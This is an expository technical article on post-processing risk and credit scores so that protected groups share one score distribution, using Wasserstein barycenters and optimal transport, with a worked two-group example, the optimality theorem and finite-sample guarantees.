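# Wasserstein barycenters for repairing group-conditional score distributions with regularised optimal transport

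## Score distributions that differ between groups, and what repair means

A scoring model gives each person a number, which a lender, an employer or a court uses to decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. Such models often give members of one protected group lower scores overall than members of another. A protected group is people who share a characteristic, such as gender or ethnic origin, that for legal or ethical reasons should not decide the outcome. Score repair changes the numbers so that every group has the same distribution of scores. One method moves every group's scores to a common distribution, the Wasserstein barycenter. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement.

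Deleting the characteristic from the model's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs carry much of the same information. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) used the criminal histories of people at sentencing to predict re-arrest, and found that the predictions still differed by race after they left race out.

A few terms recur throughout. The raw score is the number the model gives a person before any repair, and the repaired score is the number that replaces it. The group-conditional score distribution is the distribution of scores among the members of one group. Two functions describe it. The cumulative distribution function F takes a score t and returns the share of the group that scores t or less. The quantile function Q works in the other direction: it takes a share u and returns the score below which that share of the group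 falls. (Where ties or gaps make this ambiguous, Q(u) is the smallest score t with F(t) ≥ u.)

Suppose a population is scored from 0 to 100. Group A makes up 70% of the population, and its scores are normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, written N(60, 10²). Group B makes up 30%, with scores N(45, 15²). About 0.15% of B would fall outside the scale, too little to matter. Someone in B with a raw score of 60 is one standard deviation above B's mean, so F_B(60) is about 0.84. The score at the same rank in group A is Q_A(0.84), about 70.

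### One threshold or every threshold

Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores 60 or more. Half of A and about 16% of B pass, so B's acceptance rate is 0.32 times A's.

That ratio is the basis of the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has advocated for use in hiring. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, used the rule to define disparate impact, which a set of decisions has if the minority's acceptance rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. They add that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to the usual practice of computing one such number and comparing it with a fixed cut-off, because chance alone can push a small group across the cut-off.

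At a threshold of 60, the lender could satisfy the rule by adding a little over 11 points to every score in B, which would raise B's acceptance rate to 40%. Adding 15 points would close the gap. B's scores would then follow N(60, 15²), half of each group would pass, and the groups would have the same average score. But the lender may later want a different threshold.

| Threshold | A accepted | B accepted, raw scores | B accepted, 15 points added |
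|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 60 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 75 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

After adding 15 points to B's scores, A still has the higher acceptance rate at a threshold of 45, but B's rate at 75 is more than twice A's. This is because the shift moved the middle of B's distribution without changing its wider spread. In the last row, the raw scores give both groups the same acceptance rate at a threshold of 90, even though their distributions differ.

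Demographic parity, in the sense used from here on, asks for more: the score has the same distribution in every group, so acceptance rates agree at every threshold. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, write the condition as

sup_t | F_A(t) − F_B(t) | = 0,

where the supremum picks out the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions at any threshold t. For the raw scores above, that largest gap is about 47 percentage points, at a threshold near 50. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call the condition strong demographic parity, to separate it from parity at a single threshold.

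Many published methods aim for, and measure, less than full equality of score distributions. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, criticise two common measures, the gap in acceptance rates at one threshold and the gap in average scores. The first depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group passes and the gap is zero, but at 0.6 the gap is one half (the paper prints 0.67, apparently a slip). Equal averages can also hide differences. If four members of a group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, their average is 0.5, the same as in a group where everybody scores 0.5, yet a threshold of 0.45 admits one in five of the first group and all of the second. Han and colleagues also trained a neural network on US census data with a penalty on the gap between the average scores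 of men and women. The averages came out almost the same, but the distributions still differed. Such differences matter in practice because thresholds change, for instance when a college has a different number of applicants and places each year.

*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Charpentier, Hu and Ratz, 2023) uses French motor insurance data in which the predicted chance of a claim within a year averages 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. Raising every woman's prediction by about 6% and lowering every man's by about 3% equalises the averages. Charpentier and colleagues find this too simple because it ignores all other differences between the two distributions.

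### Moving one distribution onto another

To make whole distributions agree, a repair has to say where each score goes. A transport map is a rule T that sends each raw score x to one new score T(x), so that the group as a whole takes on a chosen target distribution. To give group B the distribution of group A, one can use

T(x) = 60 + (10/15)(x − 45),

which sends 45 to 60, 60 to 70, and leaves 90 where it is. Plenty of other maps reach the same target. Flipping the sign of the second term gives one, and it would hand the best scores to those who had the worst.

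The two maps differ in how far they move people's scores. The average squared movement is 250 under the first map and 850 under the flipped one. The Wasserstein distance W2 is the square root of the smallest average squared movement that turns one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions on a line, Charpentier and colleagues quote a closed formula in which W2² is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Here that is 15² + 5² = 250, so no map has a smaller average squared movement than the first, and W2 is about 15.8 points.

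Matching equal ranks always wins in one dimension, and two people are enough to see why. Suppose scores of 40 and 50 have to move to 55 and 60. Keeping the order costs 15² + 10² = 325. Crossing over costs 20² + 5² = 425. In general, for x < x′ and y < y′, crossing costs 2(x′ − x)(y′ − y) more than keeping the order, which is never negative, so one can take any assignment and uncross its pairs without raising the total. The best map from a distribution μ to a distribution ν therefore looks up a person's rank in μ and returns the score at that rank in ν:

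T(x) = Q_ν(F_μ(x)), with W2(μ, ν)² = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u))² du.

A map can fail when many people share a score. If a fifth of a group sits at exactly 50 and the target has nobody bunched together, no rule that sends 50 to a single place can reach it. A transport plan relaxes the rule and may split people with the same score among several new scores. Formally it is a joint distribution γ of old and new scores: summed over the new scores it gives back μ, and summed over the old ones it gives ν. The general definition of the distance uses plans,

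W2(μ, ν)² = min_γ ∫ (x − y)² dγ(x, y),

and it agrees with the rank formula whenever scores are single numbers. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the condition under which the best plan in one dimension is also a map, namely that no single score holds a positive share of the starting group.

W1, a close relative of W2, uses the average absolute movement instead of the squared one. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all thresholds. It also equals the expected share of decisions that change when the optimal transport map replaces one distribution with the other and the threshold is drawn at random. In the running example, W1 is 15 points on a scale of 100, so the average gap is about 15 percentage points. W2 has no such direct interpretation in terms of decisions. It penalises a few long moves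 more than many short ones, and it is tied to squared prediction error, a connection that turned out to be very important.

When each person has a single score, the repair needs only sorting. If a score has several components, people can't be ranked in the same way, because points in a plane have no natural order. Entropic regularisation smooths the transport problem so that a computer can solve it quickly. It is useful for scores with several components, for computation on a fixed grid of scores, and for training a model with gradients. An organisation that has one score per applicant and knows each applicant's group can do without it.

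Moving group B's score distribution onto group A's would achieve demographic parity, but it would change only B's scores. The barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared W2 distances to all the groups' distributions, so using it as the target moves each group's distribution part of the way toward the others.

### Repairing the data, the training or the finished scores

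Developers can intervene at three points, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the customary names for them.

Pre-processing changes the training data before anyone fits a model. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) gives a practical reason for it: many companies would find it too intrusive to have to change how they build a model or explain how they chose it. If the repaired inputs have the same joint distribution in every group, any classifier that uses only those inputs will accept every group at the same rate. However, the repair may obscure information the classifier needs.

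In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training. Jiang and colleagues, for example, add a penalty to the loss of a logistic regression, proportional to the W1 distance between each group's scores and their barycenter. One variant of their method does not require a person's group at prediction time, which can be an advantage. However, the 2026 review describes methods of this type as computationally demanding and tied to a particular model.

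Post-processing, the main case in what follows, changes a model's scores without changing the model. Chzhen and colleagues point out that it works with any existing model and that the repair step needs only people's features and groups, not their outcomes. An organisation can therefore repair a score it bought from someone else. However, it must know the group of every new person it scores, because the same raw score leads to different repaired scores in A and B.

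### Where the idea came from

The first repairs of this kind modified the training data. Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify that no classifier trained on a given data set could have disparate impact, so they tested whether a person's group could be guessed from the remaining attributes. They measured the guesses by their balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 1/2 for a coin toss. They proved that disparate impact is possible exactly when some way of guessing has a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8 or lower, where β is the share of the minority that the classifier selects. At a threshold of 60 in the running example, β is 0.16 and the bound is 0.48. Guessing "A" for everyone who passes and "B" for everyone else is wrong for half of A and 16% of B. The balanced error rate is therefore 0.33, well below the bound, so the scores fail the test.

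For each attribute, their repair replaces a person's value with the median, across groups, of the values at the same rank. It leaves the outcomes and the order within each group unchanged. In their invented example, women's scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, follow N(550, 100²) and men's follow N(400, 50²). The repair moves both groups to N(475, 75²). A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's average, both receive 625. On three data sets, including the promotion exams of 118 firefighters from the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, they reported better accuracy at any given level of fairness than the methods they compared against.

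This "median" distribution minimises the sum of W1 distances to the groups. With only two groups, every value between the two group quantiles gives the same sum, so the criterion does not pick the midpoint. Squaring the distances makes the target unique, and weights let it reflect the size of each group. In 2017 Hacker and Wiedemann proposed the W2 barycenter as the common target for scores. Their proposal later became the continuous fairness algorithm, which can move scores only part of the way to the target. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) credits Gordaliza and colleagues with bringing barycenters into fairness, but Gordaliza co-wrote the 2018 paper by del Barrio and colleagues, which already cites Hacker and Wiedemann. The 2018 paper extended the repair to data with several dimensions.

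Earlier work treated the barycenter as a sensible compromise between the groups. In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues and, independently, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* showed that, under mild conditions, the predictor with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy demographic parity has scores distributed as the W2 barycenter. Research on both branches continues. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* still uses the repair of training data as a benchmark for new ways to compute barycenters, and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) replaces squared movement with the expected prediction loss from changing a score.

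## The barycenter as common target, and the map for each group

The weighted average of several numbers is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, 60 and 45 average to 55.5, and any other number has a larger sum. Agueh and Carlier (2010), in *Barycenters in the Wasserstein space*, applied the same definition to distributions. Let μ_s be the distribution of raw scores in group s and w_s the weight of that group, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. The barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises

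Σ_s w_s W2(μ_s, ν)².

The smallest value of this sum is the unfairness U. If all groups have the same distribution, U is zero, because that distribution is at distance zero from each of them. If two groups differ, U is positive, because no ν can be at distance zero from both. For now, w_s is the group's share of the population.

### When a barycenter exists and is unique

Agueh and Carlier proved that a barycenter exists whenever every group's scores have finite variance, as scores on a bounded scale always do. They take a sequence of distributions whose sums of squared distances to the groups' distributions approach the lowest possible value. None of these distributions can have much mass far from the groups' scores, because that would make its sum large. A subsequence therefore converges, and its limit attains the lowest value.

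The barycenter may not be unique when scores have two components. Suppose two equally weighted groups have two members each, with one group at two opposite corners of a square and the other at the remaining corners. Pairing members of different groups along the horizontal sides gives the same total distance as pairing them along the vertical sides, but the midpoints are different, and either set of midpoints is a barycenter. Agueh and Carlier ruled out such cases by assuming that at least one group is spread out, which in a plane means that no point or curve holds a positive share of that group.

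A single score per person needs no such assumption. Bertrand and Ma (2026) explain why in *Wasserstein barycenters on metric graphs*. The space of distributions on a line is flat under the W2 distance, so one can represent each distribution by its quantile function and average these like ordinary functions. The line is a special case. The paper studies networks of line segments joined at their ends, where barycenters need not be unique. On a network of three arms that meet at one point, three distributions spread smoothly over the outer halves of the arms have a barycenter with all its mass at the junction.

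### Averaging the quantile functions

On a line, the best transport matches equal ranks, and the weighted sum becomes a single integral over ranks:

Σ_s w_s W2(μ_s, ν)² = ∫₀¹ Σ_s w_s (Q_s(u) − Q_ν(u))² du.

At each rank u, the task is to choose one number that is as close as possible to the groups' scores at that rank. The best choice is their weighted average,

Q̄(u) = Σ_s w_s Q_s(u),

because for any other number q

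Σ_s w_s (Q_s(u) − q)² = Σ_s w_s (Q_s(u) − Q̄(u))² + (Q̄(u) − q)².

Choosing a value separately at each rank works only if the chosen values form a quantile function, which must be nondecreasing. Each Q_s is nondecreasing, so their weighted average Q̄ is too. The barycenter, written ν̄ from here on, is therefore unique and has quantile function Q̄. Each of its quantiles, including the median, is the weighted average of the groups' corresponding quantiles. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) relies on the same rule when the groups are a random draw from a larger collection of distributions.

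Two useful formulas come out of this algebra. U is the variance of the groups' scores at the same rank, averaged over all ranks, and with two groups it equals w_A w_B W2(μ_A, μ_B)². For any other target ν, the weighted sum is

Σ_s w_s W2(μ_s, ν)² = U + W2(ν̄, ν)²,

so the extra movement that a different target requires is its squared distance from the barycenter.

The map for group s looks up a person's rank in the group and returns the barycenter's score at that rank:

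T_s(x) = Q̄(F_s(x)).

### The example, fully repaired

In the running example, group A is 70% of the population with raw scores N(60, 10²), and group B is 30% with N(45, 15²). The quantile function of a normal distribution is its mean plus its standard deviation times z(u), where z is the quantile function of N(0, 1). Averaging two such functions averages the means and the standard deviations (not the variances). The barycenter is therefore normal, with mean 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5 and standard deviation 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5. The maps are

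T_A(x) = 55.5 + 1.15 (x − 60),
T_B(x) = 55.5 + 0.767 (x − 45).

A raw score of 60 becomes 55.5 in A and 67 in B. A raw score of 70 in A, which has the same rank as 60 in B, also becomes 67. The map for A stretches that group's scores slightly, and the map for B compresses that group's scores. Both maps leave a score of 90 unchanged, because 90 is three standard deviations above the average in each group. Below 90, everyone in A loses points and everyone in B gains points.

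The average squared change is 4.5² + 1.5² = 22.5 in A and 10.5² + 3.5² = 122.5 in B. Weighting these by the groups' shares gives U = 52.5, which agrees with 0.7 × 0.3 × 250 from the two-group formula. The square root of U, about 7.2 points, is a typical size for the change in a person's score.

| Threshold | A, raw | B, raw | Everyone, raw | Each group, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 81.9% |
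| 60 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 39.8% | 34.8% |
| 75 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| 90 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The groups now have equal acceptance rates at every threshold, but a lender who keeps the threshold at 60 accepts about 35% of applicants instead of 40%. The average score is still 55.5, but the repaired scores are less spread out than the raw scores of the whole population, so fewer people score far above the average. To keep accepting 40%, the lender would have to lower the threshold to about 58.5.

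A repaired score of 60 corresponds to a raw score of 63.9 in group A and 50.9 in group B, so the lender is in effect applying a different raw-score threshold to each group.

### Why the barycenter gives the most accurate scores

So far, the barycenter is simply the target that requires the least squared movement. Chzhen and colleagues connected it to prediction. Let X stand for a person's features, S for the group, Y for the outcome and f(X, S) for the raw score. Suppose that f is the best possible prediction, meaning the average outcome among people with the same features and group. The remaining error Y − f then averages to zero for people of every kind, and for any other score g

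E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)².

The first term on the right does not depend on g. The most accurate score that satisfies demographic parity is therefore the one that changes f the least. The theorem gives the size of that change and the score that achieves it. If the raw scores in each group have a density, then

min E(f − g)² = U,

where the minimum runs over all scores g with demographic parity, and the best score is

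g*(x, s) = Σ_t w_t Q_t(F_s(f(x, s))),

which is the averaged quantile function applied to the person's rank within the group. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any score g that satisfies demographic parity, and let ν be its distribution, which is the same in every group. Within group s, f and g pair each person's raw score with a new score, so together they form a transport plan from μ_s to ν. No plan has an average squared movement below W2(μ_s, ν)². Hence E[(f − g)² | S = s] ≥ W2(μ_s, ν)².

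2. Averaging over the groups gives E(f − g)² ≥ Σ_s w_s W2(μ_s, ν)². By the definition of U, the right-hand side is at least U, whatever ν is. No score with demographic parity can therefore change f by less than U.

3. Now consider g*. Because the raw scores in group s have a density, there are no ties, and the ranks F_s(f) of its members are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same is true in every other group. Since g* applies one function, Q̄, to evenly spread ranks, it gives every group the same distribution, namely the barycenter. So g* satisfies demographic parity.

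4. Within each group, g* matches equal ranks, which is the cheapest way to turn μ_s into the barycenter. Hence E[(f − g*)² | S = s] = W2(μ_s, ν̄)², and averaging over the groups gives exactly U, the lower bound from step 2.

The first two steps follow Le Gouic and colleagues, whose argument is shorter than the one in Chzhen and colleagues' appendix.

In step 1, g may use all of a person's features in any way, while g* uses only the raw score and the group. Rebuilding the model from scratch under demographic parity can therefore do no better than repairing the best unrestricted model. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) proves a similar result for models learned from limited data. Under certain conditions, repairing the best ordinary model achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor.

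The four steps work for any score f with a density in each group, even if f is not the best prediction. Among scores that satisfy demographic parity, g* is then the closest to f in squared distance. But it may not be the most accurate of them, because f may have errors that a better model would avoid.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose f predicts what the market would pay a candidate. To set a salary for someone in group 1, an employer finds the candidate in group 2 with the same rank within that group, and pays both of them the weighted average of their two market salaries. If the market salaries are a for the candidate in group 1 and b for the candidate in group 2, the employer pays the pair (w_2 − w_1)(b − a) more than their combined market salaries. This difference is positive when the candidate from the larger group has the higher market salary.

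That extra cost arises only because the pair contains one person from each group. In the running example, candidates from A and B at the 84th percentile have raw scores of 70 and 60, and both receive 67, so their total rises from 130 to 134. But among ten people at that rank, about seven belong to A and three to B, and their total is 670 both before and after the repair. An employer whose staff matches the population shares would pay the same total as before.

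In the salary example, "accurate" in the theorem means close to current market salaries, which, as Chzhen and colleagues note, may themselves be discriminatory. A score that departs from them is less accurate in this sense, but it may be closer to what people would earn in a fair market.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumption that raw scores have a density rules out ties, which are common in practice. For example, a model that sorts people into twenty risk classes produces only twenty different scores. The barycenter has ties only at ranks where every group has them, so moving a group with ties to the barycenter often requires a transport plan, which can split people with the same raw score across different repaired scores, rather than a map, which can't.

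Le Gouic and colleagues build such a plan by randomising. If the people with a tied score occupy the ranks from 40% to 60% of their group, each draws a random rank from that range and receives the barycenter's score at that rank. This restores demographic parity and the minimum U, but two people with the same raw score in the same group can receive different repaired scores by chance. Giving them all the same score avoids this randomness but no longer achieves exact parity.

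The theorem also assumes that each person's group is known at prediction time. Chzhen and colleagues left for future work the case where the model may not use the group.

### Other possible targets

Any target distribution ν, not only the barycenter, produces demographic parity if each group's map matches ranks, so that the repaired score is Q_ν(F_s(x)). If ν has no ties, the order of people in the whole population depends only on their ranks within their groups. A college that admits the 500 applicants with the highest repaired scores would therefore admit the same 500 under any such ν. The choice of ν matters when the score's value is used directly, as with a fixed threshold, an insurance premium or a predicted probability.

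The table compares five targets in the running example. The fourth column is the weighted sum that the barycenter minimises.

| Target | Squared change in A | Squared change in B | Average over everyone | Share above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter, population shares: N(55.5, 11.5²) | 22.5 | 122.5 | 52.5 | 35% |
| Pooled mixture: mean 55.5, standard deviation 13.6 | 36 | 116 | 60 | 40% |
| Barycenter, equal weights: N(52.5, 12.5²) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 27% |
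| A's distribution: N(60, 10²) | 0 | 250 | 75 | 50% |
| B's distribution: N(45, 15²) | 250 | 0 | 175 | 16% |

In 2012, Dwork and colleagues moved the disadvantaged group onto the favoured group's distribution. In the example, this leaves A's scores alone and raises B's by 15 points on average, so hardly anyone's score falls. Measured in absolute rather than squared points, it also changes scores less than the barycenter does, by an average of 4.5 points per person against 6.3. However, the population's average score rises from 55.5 to 60, so if the scores predict repayment, the lender will now expect more repayments than it will get. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) raise a different objection in *Matching Code and Law*, that this target imposes one group's distribution on all the others.

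The pooled mixture is the distribution of raw scores in the whole population. It averages the groups' cumulative distribution functions, whereas the barycenter averages their quantile functions. Using the pooled mixture as the target keeps the overall share of people above any threshold unchanged, which is convenient for a lender who can't easily change the threshold. In the example, it requires modestly more squared movement than the barycenter, about 60 compared with 52.5.

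The mixture does worse when the groups are far apart compared with the spread within them. Suppose everyone in A scores within a point of 60 and everyone in B within a point of 40. The mixture has 70% of its mass near 60 and 30% near 40. To match it, the bottom 30% of A must drop by about 20 points, although their raw scores are almost the same as the rest of A's, and the top 70% of B must rise by about 20 points. With the barycenter as the target, everyone ends up near 54, and the average squared change is about 84 instead of 168.

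Zehlike and colleagues also contrast their target with the W1 "median" of Feldman and colleagues' repair. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) shows that if one of two distributions has more than half of the weight, it is the median. There are several medians only when the weights are equal. In the running example with population shares, the W1 median is therefore A's distribution, and B has no influence on it.

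Carlier and colleagues study medians for their robustness. With equal weights, moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting at least half of the distributions, while corrupting a single one is enough to move a barycenter that far. This robustness is useful when some of the data may be faulty. In score repair, however, it lets a majority group set the target alone, which is hard to defend as a compromise.

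Zehlike and colleagues justify squared distances by arguing that a score loses usefulness at an increasing rate as it moves away from the truth. They prove that the barycenter and the optimal maps together also minimise the change in the gaps between members of the same group. For two members with raw scores x and y, this change is measured as half the squared difference between T_s(x) − T_s(y) and x − y, averaged over all pairs in the group and then over the groups. In the running example it is 5.25, and the remaining 47.25 of U comes from moving the groups' averages together.

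Adding a constant to every repaired score preserves demographic parity and the gaps within groups. A lender who wants to keep both the threshold of 60 and the acceptance rate of 40% could therefore add about 1.5 points to every repaired score, which would raise the average squared change only from 52.5 to about 54.7.

Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of using the barycenter as the target. It lies between the groups' score distributions, so the repair lowers the scores of whichever group scores higher. If a generally disadvantaged group does unusually well on one test, it loses part of that advantage. Zehlike and colleagues therefore recommend checking how each group performs before choosing how strongly to repair its scores.

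### What the weights do

With two groups, the barycenter lies on the shortest path between the two distributions, and the weights fix its position. McCann described this path in 1997, before Agueh and Carlier extended the idea to more than two distributions. Group A is w_B × W2(μ_A, μ_B) from the barycenter and group B is w_A × W2(μ_A, μ_B) from it, so the smaller group moves further. In the example, the distances are about 4.7 points for A and 11.1 for B.

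In Chzhen and colleagues' theorem, the weights are population shares because the prediction error is an average over people. Fukuchi states the theorem for arbitrary weights, which are part of the definition of the error. Choosing them means deciding how much each group's errors matter. With population shares, every person's error counts equally, whereas with equal weights, every group's average error does.

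Weighting by population share also preserves the overall average score, because the barycenter's mean is the weighted average of the groups' means. Equal weights move both groups equally far, but in the example they make the target N(52.5, 12.5²) and lower the average by three points. A raw 60 then becomes 52.5 in A and 65 in B, and only 27% of each group passes a threshold of 60.

The difference is greater when one group is very small. Suppose B made up 3% of the population instead of 30%. With population shares, the target would be about N(59.6, 10.2²), almost the same as A's distribution, so B's scores would move nearly all the way to A's. The average squared change would be about 7.3. With equal weights, the target would still be N(52.5, 12.5²). The people in A, 97% of the population, would lose 7.5 points on average, and the average squared change would be 62.5.

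With equal weights, the target also depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If A were split into two subgroups with identical score distributions and each of the three groups got a weight of one third, the target's mean would rise from 52.5 to 55, although nobody's raw score had changed. Weighting by population share would give the same target before and after the split, but that target would shift as the groups' shares changed. If B grew from 30% to 50% of a lender's applicants, a raw 60 in B would be repaired to 65 instead of 67, even if the distribution of raw scores in each group stayed the same.

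## Estimating the repair from a finite sample

The maps in the running example use exact distributions. A real organisation has only a list of scores, from which it must estimate each group's cumulative distribution function, its quantile function and its share of the population. Chzhen and colleagues use a five-step method that inserts these estimates into the formula for the most accurate score that satisfies demographic parity.

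1. Take the raw scores of N_s people from each group s and split them into two equal halves.
2. Add a small random number between −σ and σ to every score. This jitter breaks ties. Chzhen and colleagues suggest a σ of about 0.00001.
3. Sort each half.
4. When a new person from group s arrives, add jitter to that person's raw score and find the share of the group's second half that scores no higher. This share is the person's estimated rank.
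5. Look up the score at that rank in the first half of every group, and average these scores using the groups' estimated shares as weights. The average is the repaired score.

Sorting N scores takes time proportional to N log N and happens only once. Each new person then requires one search in a sorted list, which takes time proportional to log N. For a million scores, sorting takes about 20 million comparisons and each search takes about 20.

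Suppose the lender in the running example has 20 scores from group A and 10 from group B. The first half of A is 43, 49, 53, 56, 59, 62, 65, 68, 72, 78, and the first half of B is 25, 36, 44, 54, 66. The second half of B is 22, 38, 47, 55, 63. A new applicant from B with a raw score of 60 outranks four of the five people in B's second half, so the estimated rank is 0.8. In the first halves, the scores at that rank are 68 in A and 54 in B, so the repaired score is 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 54 = 63.8. With the exact distributions, it would be 67. Because the sample is so small, everyone in B with a raw score above 63 also gets the same repaired score, 74.4.

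Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025) present *EquiPy*, a free Python package for this kind of repair. They advise against fitting the maps on the model's training data, because the model's scores for people in that data can follow a different distribution from its scores for new people.

### How close the result comes to parity

Chzhen and colleagues proved two guarantees that hold for any model and any distribution of scores. In both, N is the size of the smaller group before the split.

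The first guarantee is that, averaged over all the samples the organisation might have drawn, the two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 2/(N + 2) at every threshold, and are equal if the groups have equal sample sizes. The proof compares a new member of a group with the n people in the second half of that group's sample. All of them come from the same distribution and jitter rules out ties, so the new member is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. If n is the same in both groups, a new member's rank has the same distribution in both, and so does the repaired score.

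But an organisation fits its maps on one sample, which may be unrepresentative. The second guarantee is that, for maps fitted on a single sample, the expected value of the largest gap in acceptance rates across all thresholds is at most 6/√(N + 1). This bound is loose, since for two groups of N people each, large-sample theory gives an expected largest gap of about 1.7/√N.

| N | First guarantee | Second guarantee | Approximate expected gap |
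|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With 100 people in the smaller group, the second guarantee limits the expected gap to 60 percentage points. This is of little use in the running example, where the raw scores differ by only 47 points. With 10,000 people, the limit falls to 6 points.

In Chzhen and colleagues' experiments on data about crime in 1,994 US communities, the repair reduced the largest gap from about 0.5 to between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the model. Much of the remaining gap may be chance, because two test groups of about 300 communities each would differ by about 0.07 on average even if their distributions were identical. The results for 649 Portuguese students, 30% of them held out for testing, are harder to explain, because the reported gaps are only 0.02 to 0.04 and chance alone should produce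 about 0.12. Perhaps the maps were fitted partly on the test students' own scores, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how the repair works for new people.

### How close the scores come to the best ones

A score can have equal distributions across groups and still be inaccurate, so Chzhen and colleagues also bounded the average absolute difference between the estimated repaired score and the best score with demographic parity. Up to a constant factor, this difference is at most the largest of three terms. The first is the model's error. The second, Σ_s w_s/√N_s, comes from estimating the groups' distributions, and the third, of order 1/√N for a total sample of N people, comes from estimating their shares. Scores without known outcomes are usually plentiful, so the model's error tends to be the largest term.

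Fukuchi's result on the lowest possible worst-case error, called the minimax error, also comes with a rate. Measured as an expected squared distance from the best fair score, the minimax error under demographic parity is at least that of ordinary regression. It is at most a constant times the sum of that error and

(n / ln n)^(−α/(α+β)),

where n is the sample size, α describes how quickly simple maps approximate the true ones, and β how quickly the set of simple maps grows as the approximation improves. If the true maps have γ derivatives, this term shrinks roughly like n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)), which is n^(−2/3) for one derivative and n^(−4/5) for two. Learning the model is usually harder than learning the maps, because a model has many inputs and a map has only one. In such cases demographic parity does not change the rate at which the error falls, and developers can put their effort into the ordinary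 model.

Fukuchi's gain over the 2020 bound is in the assumptions, not the rate. Fukuchi presents the new bound as an improvement on the 2020 bound, which can't fall faster than n^(−1/2), but the 2020 bound is for absolute error and the new one is for squared error. The square root of the new term never falls faster than n^(−1/2) either. The 2020 proof requires each group's scores to have a density between two fixed positive bounds, and large model errors to be very rare. Fukuchi needs only a bound on the model's expected squared error, a milder condition on the score distributions, and maps whose slopes stay between fixed positive limits (the slopes are 1.15 and 0.77 in the running example).

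Fukuchi's method guarantees parity only as the sample size goes to infinity. It also requires a search over a constrained family of functions, which Fukuchi acknowledges may be hard to compute, whereas the five steps above need only sorting.

### Small groups

An average over the whole population can hide a badly estimated map for a small group. Suppose a sample contains 970 people from one group and 30 from another. In the second term of Chzhen and colleagues' error bound, the small group's 1/√N_s is nearly six times the large group's, but its weight is 3%, so it contributes only 15% of the sum. The small group's error barely changes the target, because the group has little influence on it. The error mainly affects the group's own members, whose ranks come from 15 scores.

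Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair using Optimal Transport*, studied the same problem in the repair of training data. They collect data from each subgroup until one more observation hardly changes the estimate of its distribution. The number of people required then depends on the shape of the subgroup's distribution, not on its share of the population. They prefer this to setting a minimum sample size in advance, although the analyst must still decide beforehand how small the change must be to stop collecting.

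Such a rule shows when a sample is too small, but a larger one can be hard to collect. If a group is 1% of the population and its map needs 500 members, a random sample must include about 50,000 people. Collecting data about protected characteristics is also expensive, as Langbridge and colleagues point out, and privacy law restricts it.

### Tied and coarse scores

Jitter ranks tied people at random, as Le Gouic and colleagues' method does, so the guarantees hold even for a model that produces only a few different scores. If σ is less than half the smallest difference between distinct scores, people with different scores keep their order. EquiPy's default of 0.0001 preserves the order of whole-number scores but could reorder people whose predicted probabilities differ only in the fifth decimal place.

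A tiny jitter can greatly change the repaired score of someone whose raw score is tied with others. Suppose a fifth of group B has a raw score of exactly 50 and occupies the ranks from 40% to 60%, where group A's scores run from 57.5 to 62.5. These members of B receive repaired scores between 55.2 and 58.8, depending on a random jitter of about 0.00001. The method also draws new jitter every time it scores someone, so the same applicant could be rejected one day and accepted the next. Storing each person's draw would prevent this.

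### Drift after the maps are fitted

Both guarantees assume that new people come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the lender fits the maps perfectly, so that a larger sample could not improve them, and B's average raw score then rises from 45 to 50. The old map gives each raw score the same repaired score as before, so B's repaired scores now average 59.3, while A's still average 55.5. The largest gap in acceptance rates is about 13 percentage points, now in favour of B.

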